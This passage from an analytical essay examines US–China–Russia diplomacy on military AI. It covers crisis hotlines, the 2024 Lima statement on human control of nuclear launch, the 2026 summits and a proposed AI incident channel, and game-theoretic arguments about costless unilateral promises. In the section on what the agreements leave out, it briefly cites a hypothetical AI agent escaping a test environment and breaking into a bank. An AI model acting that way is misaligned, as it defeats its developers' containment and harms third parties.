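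The best evidence for these channels comes from October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took the call, and Milley called him again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Premise A3 is about dangers like this one, in which a government holds a false belief that its rival could correct. But it isn't publicly known whether Li believed Milley.

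### The contacts that Beijing cut

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between theatre commanders, the regular defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement, which were the main forum for preventing accidents. That same week, China made accidents more likely by holding its largest exercises around Taiwan up to that time.

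The visit was only one cause. In 2023 a Pentagon official said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for contact between senior defence leaders since 2021. When an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry refused, and later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. American officials wanted the line for use in crises, but Beijing made talks conditional on better American behaviour.

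Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts at a summit in California in November 2023. Officers met again under the 1998 agreement in April 2024, and theatre commanders spoke by video that September. American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts by Chinese pilots after late 2023. If the decline began around the time of the summit, as they suggested, it started before the officers resumed their meetings. In that case, the pilots were probably responding more to a political decision than to anything agreed in the talks, and another political decision could reverse the decline.

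### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The presidents also agreed in California to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

That same month Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise the United States, Britain and France had already made to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In July, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. But on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

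The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. This remains the only specific commitment on military AI that both governments are known to have published in matching terms, and it is narrow. A person who orders a launch because a warning program has raised a false alarm still makes the decision, so the statement does not rule out automation bias, which could have led Petrov to trust a false alarm in 1983. The presidents did not define human control or provide any way to check it, and Biden had only two months left in office.

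### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged them to make shared AI risks a priority, but the meeting's lasting result was a body to negotiate tariff cuts. They agreed on an AI alert system at their second summit, in Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

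Economic officials prepared it. On the weekend before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lonergan writes that the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to become less opaque. The risks he named were AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Neither risk involves an encounter between the two countries' armed forces. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations.

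After the summit, the White House published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published an account of the presidents' conversation. Readers can compare the wording of both with the wording from Lima and from the third summit of 2026, in Shenzhen.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
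| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents affirm human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, with "the next exchange" by November, and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI"; AI "must be kept under human control" |
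| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Xi: the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

The two September texts overlap in only one phrase, in which both governments wrote that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of the technology. They differ on whether the dialogue was new. In the American version it was "established", while in the Chinese version the two countries "can continue" it, which commits neither to doing so. The American phrase "the next exchange" also implies an earlier one, presumably the talks in New York.

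The American list contained a dialogue, a deadline and a channel, but left out the principle about human control that the Chinese account of the conversation emphasised. The Chinese account did not mention the channel, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced it the day after the summit.

The two governments also used different terms for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's account of the September conversation used "AI", at least in English, as did its account of Shenzhen two months later. China may simply have been politely declining to adopt Trump's preferred term. The difference would matter more if officials had to decide whether a failure in a fairly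 simple targeting program counted as an "SI incident".

Trump limited what the talks could involve as soon as they were announced. CBS News reported that he told reporters the United States would not put on the brakes and that, since it was at least a year ahead, he was "not looking to open it up". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. These remarks are consistent with Horowitz's earlier worry about measures that require disclosure. Trump's position makes an exchange of detailed test methods less likely, but it does not rule out the channel, because a country can send a warning without disclosing much.

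### The talks between defence officials

Military talks proceeded separately. China's foreign ministry announced after the September summit that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. A defence working group then met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. This revived a working group that the two defence ministries had first held in October 2020, in the same week as Milley's first call.

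CBS News describes the memorandum and the AI channel as separate undertakings, only the second of which is about AI. In some ways a general memorandum suits the South China Sea encounter described earlier. A Chinese captain about to collide with an American vessel needs to reach somebody who can speak for the American navy, and at that moment it matters little whether software or a tired crew member caused the problem. A defence line would also reach people closer to the ships than a line run by the Treasury would.

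The captain cannot easily learn from a general memorandum what the vessel will do now that nobody is steering it. Neither government has announced talks on how uncrewed systems behave after losing contact. What happened to the 1998 meetings could also happen to the memorandum, since the ministry that would answer the calls is the one that refused Austin's.

### What Shenzhen produced

Ahead of the November summit, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders.

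Three American accounts of the result followed in two days.

- On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.
- On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that the two countries would have "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.
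- Bessent was more specific the same day, when he told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries his remarks.

The Chinese account is shorter on this subject. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own view, although elsewhere it lists things on which "the two sides agreed", such as drawing up an action plan for relations. It does not mention military AI or the incident channel.

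China has therefore not contradicted Bessent, but in this account it did not confirm his claim. Xi's sentence is broad enough to include military decisions, but it is close to what Chinese officials had said for years and would fit a conversation in which nobody mentioned weapons. The military understanding from Shenzhen rests mainly on a television interview with the treasury secretary, while for Lima there are two official texts to compare.

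Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single shot from a patrol boat, but the other two would cover it only if the shot counted as a major action. They would apply to a missile campaign, but a person could approve the campaign as a whole and let software choose each target.

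Even the narrower versions go further than the Lima statement, since they cover large conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. But the accidents that worry Horowitz and Scharre tend to begin small, with a collision or a mistaken shot that neither government would have called an operation. An understanding about major operations would apply only later, once the two sides were considering how to retaliate. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

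### Whether the channel operates

There is no public sign that the channel exists. On 10 November, Bessent spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, which suggests it was not yet in place. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had identified who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Neither Trump's remarks after Shenzhen nor the Chinese account announced that it had opened.

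As of early December 2026, the two countries have most likely agreed to have a channel but not finished building it. Governments seldom hide the opening of a hotline, because part of its purpose is to let others know it exists. They could still be using a channel quietly, and they would have reasons not to publicise a message about a dangerous failure. The presidents expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

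### What the agreements leave out

The White House did not define an incident, and it is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent seems to have had in mind events such as an AI agent escaping from an American company's test environment and breaking into a Chinese bank, or criminals using a Chinese model to attack American hospitals. A collision between an uncrewed American vessel and a Chinese patrol ship is harder to classify. It involves AI and could threaten national security, but officials might call it a maritime incident and pass it to the defence ministries. If the AI officials and the defence ministries each expected the other to handle the call, it could go unanswered, as diplomats' calls did in 2001.

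EconoTimes reports Bessent as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which leaves unclear whether a government must send them. A government whose model has gone wrong has a reason to wait, because a warning would reveal the failure and might invite blame. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models were used in cyberattacks, so a Chinese official could reasonably expect American officials to cite an admission in a speech. The agreement would be stronger if it required a first message within a fixed number of hours and allowed that message to be incomplete.

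The receiving government has no announced duties either. It need not acknowledge a warning, investigate it or delay its response while it waits for an explanation. Delaying a response would be the most burdensome of these duties but would also do the most to prevent a war, because an accurate message is of little use to a government that has already retaliated.

Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, partly because they lack verification and enforcement. The lack of verification matters much less for the channel than for the understanding Bessent described. The recipient of a message can compare it with its own records, but outsiders cannot check whether the understanding is being kept, just as they cannot tell who ordered a single shot. Neither government has proposed a solution.

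### Did the 2024 statement lead to the later steps?

The case that the Lima statement served as a building block rests on similar wording. Lonergan hears an echo of the statement in China's insistence in September 2026 that humans control AI, and Bessent's military understanding appears to extend the same idea beyond nuclear weapons.

But China's 2021 position paper on military AI had already called for human control over weapon systems, so China did not need Lima for that language. The United States, which had wanted the nuclear statement in 2024, left human control off its own list of results in September 2026. Human control would have been the natural item to include if the United States had started from the Lima text.

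The people and the subject had changed too. Diplomats and White House officials led the American side in Geneva in 2024, while Bessent ran the talks in 2026. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China generally. He was concerned about runaway agents and hackers, which the nuclear statement does not address. Nearly two years passed between Lima and the Washington summit.

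The talks probably restarted for two more immediate reasons. First, the technology had begun to alarm the people in charge of it. Trump had long resisted rules on AI, but he explained the "joint guardrails" by saying of super intelligence that "it may be too super". Second, the two governments were already meeting over tariffs and minerals and could easily add AI to the agenda. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports an economist's view that Beijing wanted to keep Trump friendly to slow American export controls.

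The Lima statement may still have helped a little. Once a Chinese leader had accepted one sentence about humans and nuclear weapons, his officials could accept a related one without asking whether the subject was permissible. Without an account from a negotiator who worked from the Lima text, the sequence is weak evidence that the first step produced the second. It does show that the two governments could agree to talk about AI while in dispute over chips. That gives some support to premise A4, although neither government has yet had to disclose anything valuable.

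### Russia

The United States and Russia have made no joint statement like the one from Lima, despite Dean's invitation. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only two votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed with 159 votes in favor. The United States and Russia do have older channels, such as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, that could carry a message about an AI accident. In March 2022 they also opened a line between their armed forces to avoid clashes over the war in Ukraine.

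Russian leaders have sometimes been easier to reach than Chinese ones. The day after a Russian fighter struck the American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister and Milley to the chief of the general staff, even though Washington was arming Ukraine against Russia. The calls at least let both sides discuss the incident before either acted on it. Five weeks earlier, the Chinese defence ministry had refused Austin's call about a balloon. The United States and Russia have decades of practice with hotlines, which may explain some of the difference.

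On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries' leaders, also in Shenzhen. Their four-point declaration, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The remaining points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

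The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists Trump first and Xi last, and the Chinese version reverses them. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the order of names was the main difference between the published versions, so the three governments at least agreed on a common text. That makes the omission of AI more noticeable. Two of the three had already accepted a sentence about human control over nuclear weapons, which would have fitted easily beside the declaration's sentence about nuclear war. Nobody has said publicly whether Russia objected to including it or the others failed to suggest it.

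The sentence they did include has a discouraging history. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued it jointly in 1985, and relations then improved. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France endorsed it in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could take up AI in early warning or launch decisions, but it has no timetable. It follows the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials of the three countries would keep coordinating. But Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

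## Promising only what the United States would do anyway

Nobody can enforce what Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen, but a country can still safely promise what it would do anyway. American advocates of confidence-building measures make this argument most often about nuclear weapons. Kahn (2022) proposes in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* that the five major nuclear powers jointly declare that a human will always confirm a nuclear launch. She writes that they have worked this way for decades, so putting it in writing would require no concession to an adversary.

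In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre expect that a rival who signed such an agreement and cheated would do fairly little harm, because most states would presumably sign only if the agreement already matched their practice. That explains why cheating should be rare, but not why it would do little harm. A better reason is that a secret Russian automated launch system would endanger the United States just as much if Washington had promised nothing.

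A weaker version of the claim has since spread beyond nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) promised only to avoid "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation, which leaves room for realistic ones that might still require the United States to give something up.

Supporters also expect a modest gain. On the panel transcribed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz suggested that an American promise on nuclear launch would put pressure on other countries and might later make it easier for Washington to refuse limits it disliked.

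### When a promise is free

A state loses nothing by committing to an act if, whatever its rival does, that act is at least as good for the state as the alternative.

The definition compares two American choices against the same rival. The United States would nearly always prefer an honest rival to a cheating one, but that preference is not part of the definition. If China rushes an unreliable drone into service and the drone sinks an American ship, the loss counts against an American promise to test only if the United States would have fared better by rushing too.

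In the stag hunt described earlier, a promise to test doesn't meet this condition, because a state that tests while its rival rushes gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by rushing. Suppose the payoff for testing while the rival rushes rises from 0 to 3 and the others stay the same.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 4 | 3 |
| **State rushes** | 3 | 2 |

Testing is now better by 1 in both columns, so the state does not need to estimate how likely its rival is to test. It can promise to test without asking for anything in return.

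Only the payoff for testing while the rival rushes has changed. Let *x* be that payoff, and let *p* again be the chance that the rival tests.

- Testing is worth 4*p* + *x*(1 − *p*), and rushing is worth 2 + *p*.
- If *x* is 2 or more, testing is at least as good at every value of *p*, so the promise is free.
- If *x* is below 2, testing is at least as good only when *p* ≥ (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). The threshold falls from the original two-thirds to one-third when *x* reaches 1.5.

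Two officials who agree on everything in this game except *x* can therefore disagree about whether the United States gives anything up by promising to test. One thinks that hurried weapons mostly fail, so a rival gains little by rushing, while the other thinks that a few months' lead could decide a war.

This holds only if rushing alone is worth no more than mutual testing. In the prisoner's dilemma version, rushing alone is worth 5 and mutual testing is worth 4, so a state facing an honest rival would lose a point by keeping its promise, whatever the value of *x*.

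The payoffs also change with circumstances. Horowitz and Scharre see little downside to extra testing in peacetime, since it produces weapons that work, but they accept that delay may do more harm in wartime. A general promise to test thoroughly covers both a drone that the navy expects to use in ten years, for which *x* might be 3, and a drone that it needs next month, for which *x* might be 1.

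One remedy is a conditional promise. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* notes that Britain, France and the Soviet Union, before ratifying the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war, declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Such a condition protects a state less than it seems to when the promise is about testing, because soldiers notice a gas attack, but a government may never learn that its rival skipped half its tests.

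### Promises that become expensive later

A government can promise only what it would do anyway and still find the promise restrictive ten years later. Helen Toner, who supported the nuclear declaration on the CNAS panel, called it an easy decision for the present but said it might make sense to revisit it in 10, 20 or 30 years.

That uncertainty matters less if the government can easily withdraw. Let *q* be the chance that circumstances change enough for the government to want to do what it promised not to do. Let *G* be what it would then gain by doing it, and *W* the harm from breaking its promise, including angry allies and trouble in Congress. The government will withdraw if *W* is smaller than *G*, and otherwise it will keep the promise and lose *G*. The expected loss from the promise is therefore *q* times the smaller of *G* and *W*.

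Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States will later want to do something the promise forbids, and that doing it would bring a gain of 20. If withdrawing from the promise does harm of 5 (*W* = 5), the United States would withdraw, and the expected loss from having made the promise is 0.5. If *W* is 50, it would keep the promise and forgo the gain, and the expected loss is 2. Kahn wants the nuclear powers to be free to revise their declaration as technology and practice change, which would keep *W* low.

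Announcing a choice may also change what the rival does, which the definition ignores because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In the altered game, the state always does best by testing. But suppose the rival had been testing carefully because it feared a sudden American deployment, and it starts to rush once Washington promises to take its time. Testing is still the best choice for the United States, but the announcement has lowered its payoff from 4 to 3. Being deliberately vague about its plans can sometimes help a country avoid such a loss, so a full test has to ask what the United States would lose by announcing a choice as well as by making it.

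### Human control of nuclear launch

For the United States, human control of nuclear launch comes close to passing both parts of the test. An automatic system would be most useful if an enemy could kill the president and everyone else authorised to order a launch before any of them did so. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea and command aircraft ready to fly, so an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation.

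A less secure state has a serious argument for automating retaliation. Horowitz and Scharre explain that an assured response might deter an enemy from trying to destroy the leadership first. It might also calm the leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. A ban on automated retaliation could therefore make some states quicker to launch on a false alarm.

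Suppose an automatic system would lower the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike by *a* and the chance of a panicked launch by *h*, but would add a chance *f* of launching by mistake. If the three outcomes are about equally disastrous, the system reduces the danger only when *a* + *h* is greater than *f*. For a country with well-hidden submarines, *a* and *h* are small, so even a tiny *f* is too much. It is less obvious whether the system would increase the danger for a country whose few missiles sit in known places close to its enemy.

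Some American strategists doubt that the United States belongs so clearly in the first group. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the country should build an automatic system of its own because new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, immediately rejected the idea, calling nuclear launch "the ultimate human decision".

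The United States also extends its nuclear protection to allies, and the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation could have some value for this purpose. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris. A machine programmed to retaliate for an attack on Paris would do so without a president's decision, so the United States gives up a possible source of credibility by forswearing one. The loss is probably small, because no American president has been willing to give a machine that decision, and Schwartz and Horowitz expressly decline to recommend automation to anyone.

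The promise's wording would determine how much it required of Russia. The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to transfer launch authority automatically to junior officers, but Kahn stresses that the officers still had to decide whether to launch. Russia could therefore keep such a system and truthfully say that a human would decide, unless the promise also barred machines from transferring launch authority.

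The wording also matters for the United States. Defense One (2023) reported that an early version of the American declaration on military AI committed its supporters to involve humans in any use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had gone further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

The United States gives up almost nothing by making a promise about executing the decision. But the word "informing" could also cover software that sorts satellite and radar data before an officer sees it, and American nuclear commanders have said they want AI's help with that work. The United States would still give up little if "informing" meant only that a person reviews the software's output, but its forces might have to give up something useful if a person had to examine every signal the software discarded.

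### Uncrewed bombers and submarines

The other nuclear measure in the CNAS report would forbid nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines meant to return. It would not affect missiles or torpedoes, which travel one way. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed nuclear weapons on such craft, so signing would not require any state to retire a weapon.

The safety argument for keeping a crew aboard is that they can physically stop a launch if the software fails or an intruder takes over the communications. An uncrewed bomber that loses its link has nobody on board to intervene. The B-21's designers allowed for uncrewed flight, but Kahn reports that the Air Force intends to arm the bomber with nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it.

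This promise, however, gives up an option that might one day be worth having. Uncrewed craft could stay hidden at sea or in the air for longer than a crew could endure. If better sensors made today's missile submarines easy to find, a large number of small uncrewed submarines might be a safer way to preserve the ability to retaliate, and *G* would be large. This seems unlikely in the next decade, but nobody can estimate the chance well for the next 40 years, and navies plan submarines over periods that long.

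Horowitz and Scharre reply that states could reverse the commitment if they later judged such craft both necessary and safe. They point to the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, which governments reconsidered after the Cold War. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, each time after giving six months' notice. A political promise would not require notice. Designing and building the submarines would take many years, but that delay would result from a decision not to develop them, which the United States might have made without any promise.

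The ban might also bind the two sides unequally. It would cover Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, only if Russia designed the vehicle to come back. If Poseidon is a very large torpedo, as most descriptions suggest, Russia could sign the agreement and keep the weapon. That would disappoint anyone who hoped to stop Poseidon, but it would not restrict the United States any further.

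### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. On the CNAS panel, Toner cited this as a unilateral promise that looked excellent in retrospect. Horowitz replied that it had been easy to make, because a country with nuclear weapons had no need of biological ones. Toner answered that automated nuclear weapons were just as unnecessary for a country that already had nuclear weapons under human control.

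Renouncing biological weapons looked harder at the time. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread disease over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping an offensive programme. But germs were slow, unpredictable and hard to confine to the enemy. They were also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so the United States had an interest in not showing poorer countries how to make them work, whatever Moscow did. Strategy was only part of the explanation. *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2013) attributes the decision to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

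Nixon's officials wrote the promise to exclude what the government wanted to keep. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put the decision into effect, excluded tear gas and herbicides from the limits on chemical weapons. American forces were using both in Vietnam. The memorandum also allowed the military to keep its existing chemical stocks overseas.

Other governments followed, at least on paper. Nixon (1969) endorsed that same day the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has more than 180 members, but it has no inspection system.

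The Soviet government then broke the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

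The Soviet programme put Americans in danger, but it is hard to see how an American one would have made them safer. A stock of American anthrax would not have protected anyone from smallpox, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Giving up the weapons themselves therefore sacrificed almost no security, even against a rival that cheated for nearly 20 years. The treaty may still have harmed American security if it made officials slower to look for Soviet weapons or to spend money on vaccines. Nobody can measure that harm, and the Soviet programme was secret enough that more suspicious officials might have missed it too.

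The clearest drawback came from Congress. The Office of the Historian records that the 1969 decision was meant to prepare for Senate approval of the 1925 ban on gas warfare. Senators objected to the exceptions for tear gas and herbicides and withheld approval until December 1974, after Gerald Ford's administration had agreed to renounce most first use of both in war. By then American troops had left Vietnam, so the concession did less harm than it would have in 1969. Still, the government promised more than it had intended, which is one of the drawbacks that premise B4 assumes do not exist.

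### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

George H. W. Bush made a larger unilateral promise on 27 September 1991. He said the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines.

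Most of these weapons had lost their purpose. The missiles in West Germany could reach only targets in eastern Germany, which was now part of the same country, or in neighbouring states that had just left the Soviet bloc. The army had little desire to keep nuclear artillery, and nuclear weapons took up room on ships and complicated visits to foreign ports. More urgently, Bush wanted Moscow to collect the thousands of small nuclear warheads spread across the Soviet republics while it still had a government in charge. Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking apart.

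Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. By May, Moscow had moved the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons stationed in the other republics to Russia. By comparison, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

The speed was possible partly because the promises included no inspections, which also meant nobody could confirm how many warheads Russia destroyed. American officials later accused Russia of leaving some of its promises unfulfilled. They estimate that it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States has about 200.

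The definition gives a fairly clear answer for the artillery shells. The United States would have gained little from storing shells that its army did not want, even if Russia had kept all of its own. The naval weapons are a harder case because Washington changed its mind. In 2018 the Pentagon proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, citing Russia's large tactical arsenal, and Congress has since ordered the missile to be ready by 2034.

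Bush's promise did little to stop the navy from putting nuclear cruise missiles back on its submarines. He had said that ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances", so a later president could argue that circumstances were no longer normal. The main obstacle was that the navy had retired its old nuclear cruise missile by 2013 and had nothing to replace it. A government can withdraw a promise quickly, but if it has dismantled the weapon in the meantime, it may have to go without one for more than a decade.

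### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind.

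The United States gave up very little. It had already shown that it could shoot down a satellite, most recently in 2008. American companies and agencies operate more satellites than those of any other country, so they have the most to lose from debris. The pledge covered only destructive tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. The United States remained free to build such missiles, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war.

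More than 30 countries have made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, objecting among other things that the pledge did not limit the weapons themselves. India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained. No state is known to have carried out another such test in the three years after Harris spoke, but Russia and China may have had their own reasons for holding back, so the pledge does not deserve much credit.

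Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the definition. If Russia carried out another test, the debris would threaten American satellites, and an American test in reply would only add to it. The United States is therefore better off not testing, whether or not Russia does. The rest of the world would also know about a violation, because tracking stations in several countries would detect the fragments within hours. Nautilus Institute's *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* attributes the difficulty of traditional arms control with China partly to a strategic culture of opacity. A rule about visible conduct avoids some of that difficulty because China would not have to let anyone inspect its factories.

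### How much of military AI could such promises cover?

In each of these cases, the United States mostly gave up things it valued little. Lamberth and Scharre find the same pattern across arms control, which succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals.

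Premise B2, that the United States can confine its promises to conduct that serves it anyway, is therefore easy to satisfy. Washington writes the promises and can leave out whatever it wants to keep, as Nixon's officials left out herbicides. But this may leave little to promise. Human control of nuclear launch and thorough testing in peacetime both serve American interests anyway. The accidents that worry Horowitz and Scharre most in everyday operations involve patrol boats, drones and air defences, where autonomy and speed have real military value, so the United States may not want to promise restraint there.

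The United States might promise that its patrol boats will never fire without a human's approval. If a rival jams the link to the person who gives that approval, and the rival's own boats fire automatically, the American boats cannot fire back. The value of keeping the promise therefore depends on what the rival does, so the promise has a downside.

The shoot-second rule described earlier comes closer, and Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could declare it unilaterally. An uncrewed boat can wait for the first shot without risking sailors' lives. In peacetime the United States might well prefer to lose an occasional boat than to have its software start a battle, whatever rules the Chinese navy followed. But in a war, an enemy that knew the rule could position its boats around an American group and destroy most of it in the first salvo.

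## Whether a promise that costs nothing can reassure a rival

The safest promises for the United States are those that require it to give up nothing, but a government with worse intentions could make the same promises. If a careful America and a careless one would both announce that they test their weapons thoroughly, a Chinese planner who hears the announcement still doesn't know which one made it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. This objection challenges premise C, that promises requiring no sacrifice can still inform or reassure. If it succeeds, no single promise can both reassure a rival and preserve full American freedom of action.

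### How far a promise should change a rival's mind

Suppose China gives even odds that the United States will test a new system thoroughly. A careful America would certainly promise to test. Let *r* be the chance that a careless America would make the same promise and then rush. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that an America that has made the promise is careful:

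0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*r*) = 1 / (1 + *r*)

- If a careless America would always make the promise, *r* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.
- If it would make the promise half the time, the probability rises to 2/3.
- If it would make the promise a quarter of the time, the probability rises to 0.8.

The threshold in the first version of the testing game is two-thirds, so a promise that a careless America would make half the time is just enough for China to test as well.

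The formula doesn't include what a careful America gives up by making the promise. As with Kydd's friendly gestures, what matters is how likely a careless America would be to make the same promise, so a careful one can give China useful information even by promising to do what it already intended. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is a poor signal by this standard, because almost any American president would want to keep that decision, including one who planned to rush every other military use of AI.

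A suspicious rival needs much stronger evidence. If China starts with a 20% belief that America is careful, a promise that a careless America would make a quarter of the time raises that belief only to 50%. For the belief to reach two-thirds, that frequency, *r*, would have to be 1/8 or less. China also has to estimate *r*, and a planner who thinks Americans are probably careless is likely to think they lie easily too.

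A rival can learn more from a refusal to promise than from a promise. If a careful America would always promise, only a careless one would refuse. Scharre's idea of using a declaration on nuclear launch as a minimum test of competitors relies on this reasoning. But a government may refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over chips or over who proposed the text, and a rival then learns less from the refusal.

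### Four ways to pay for a signal

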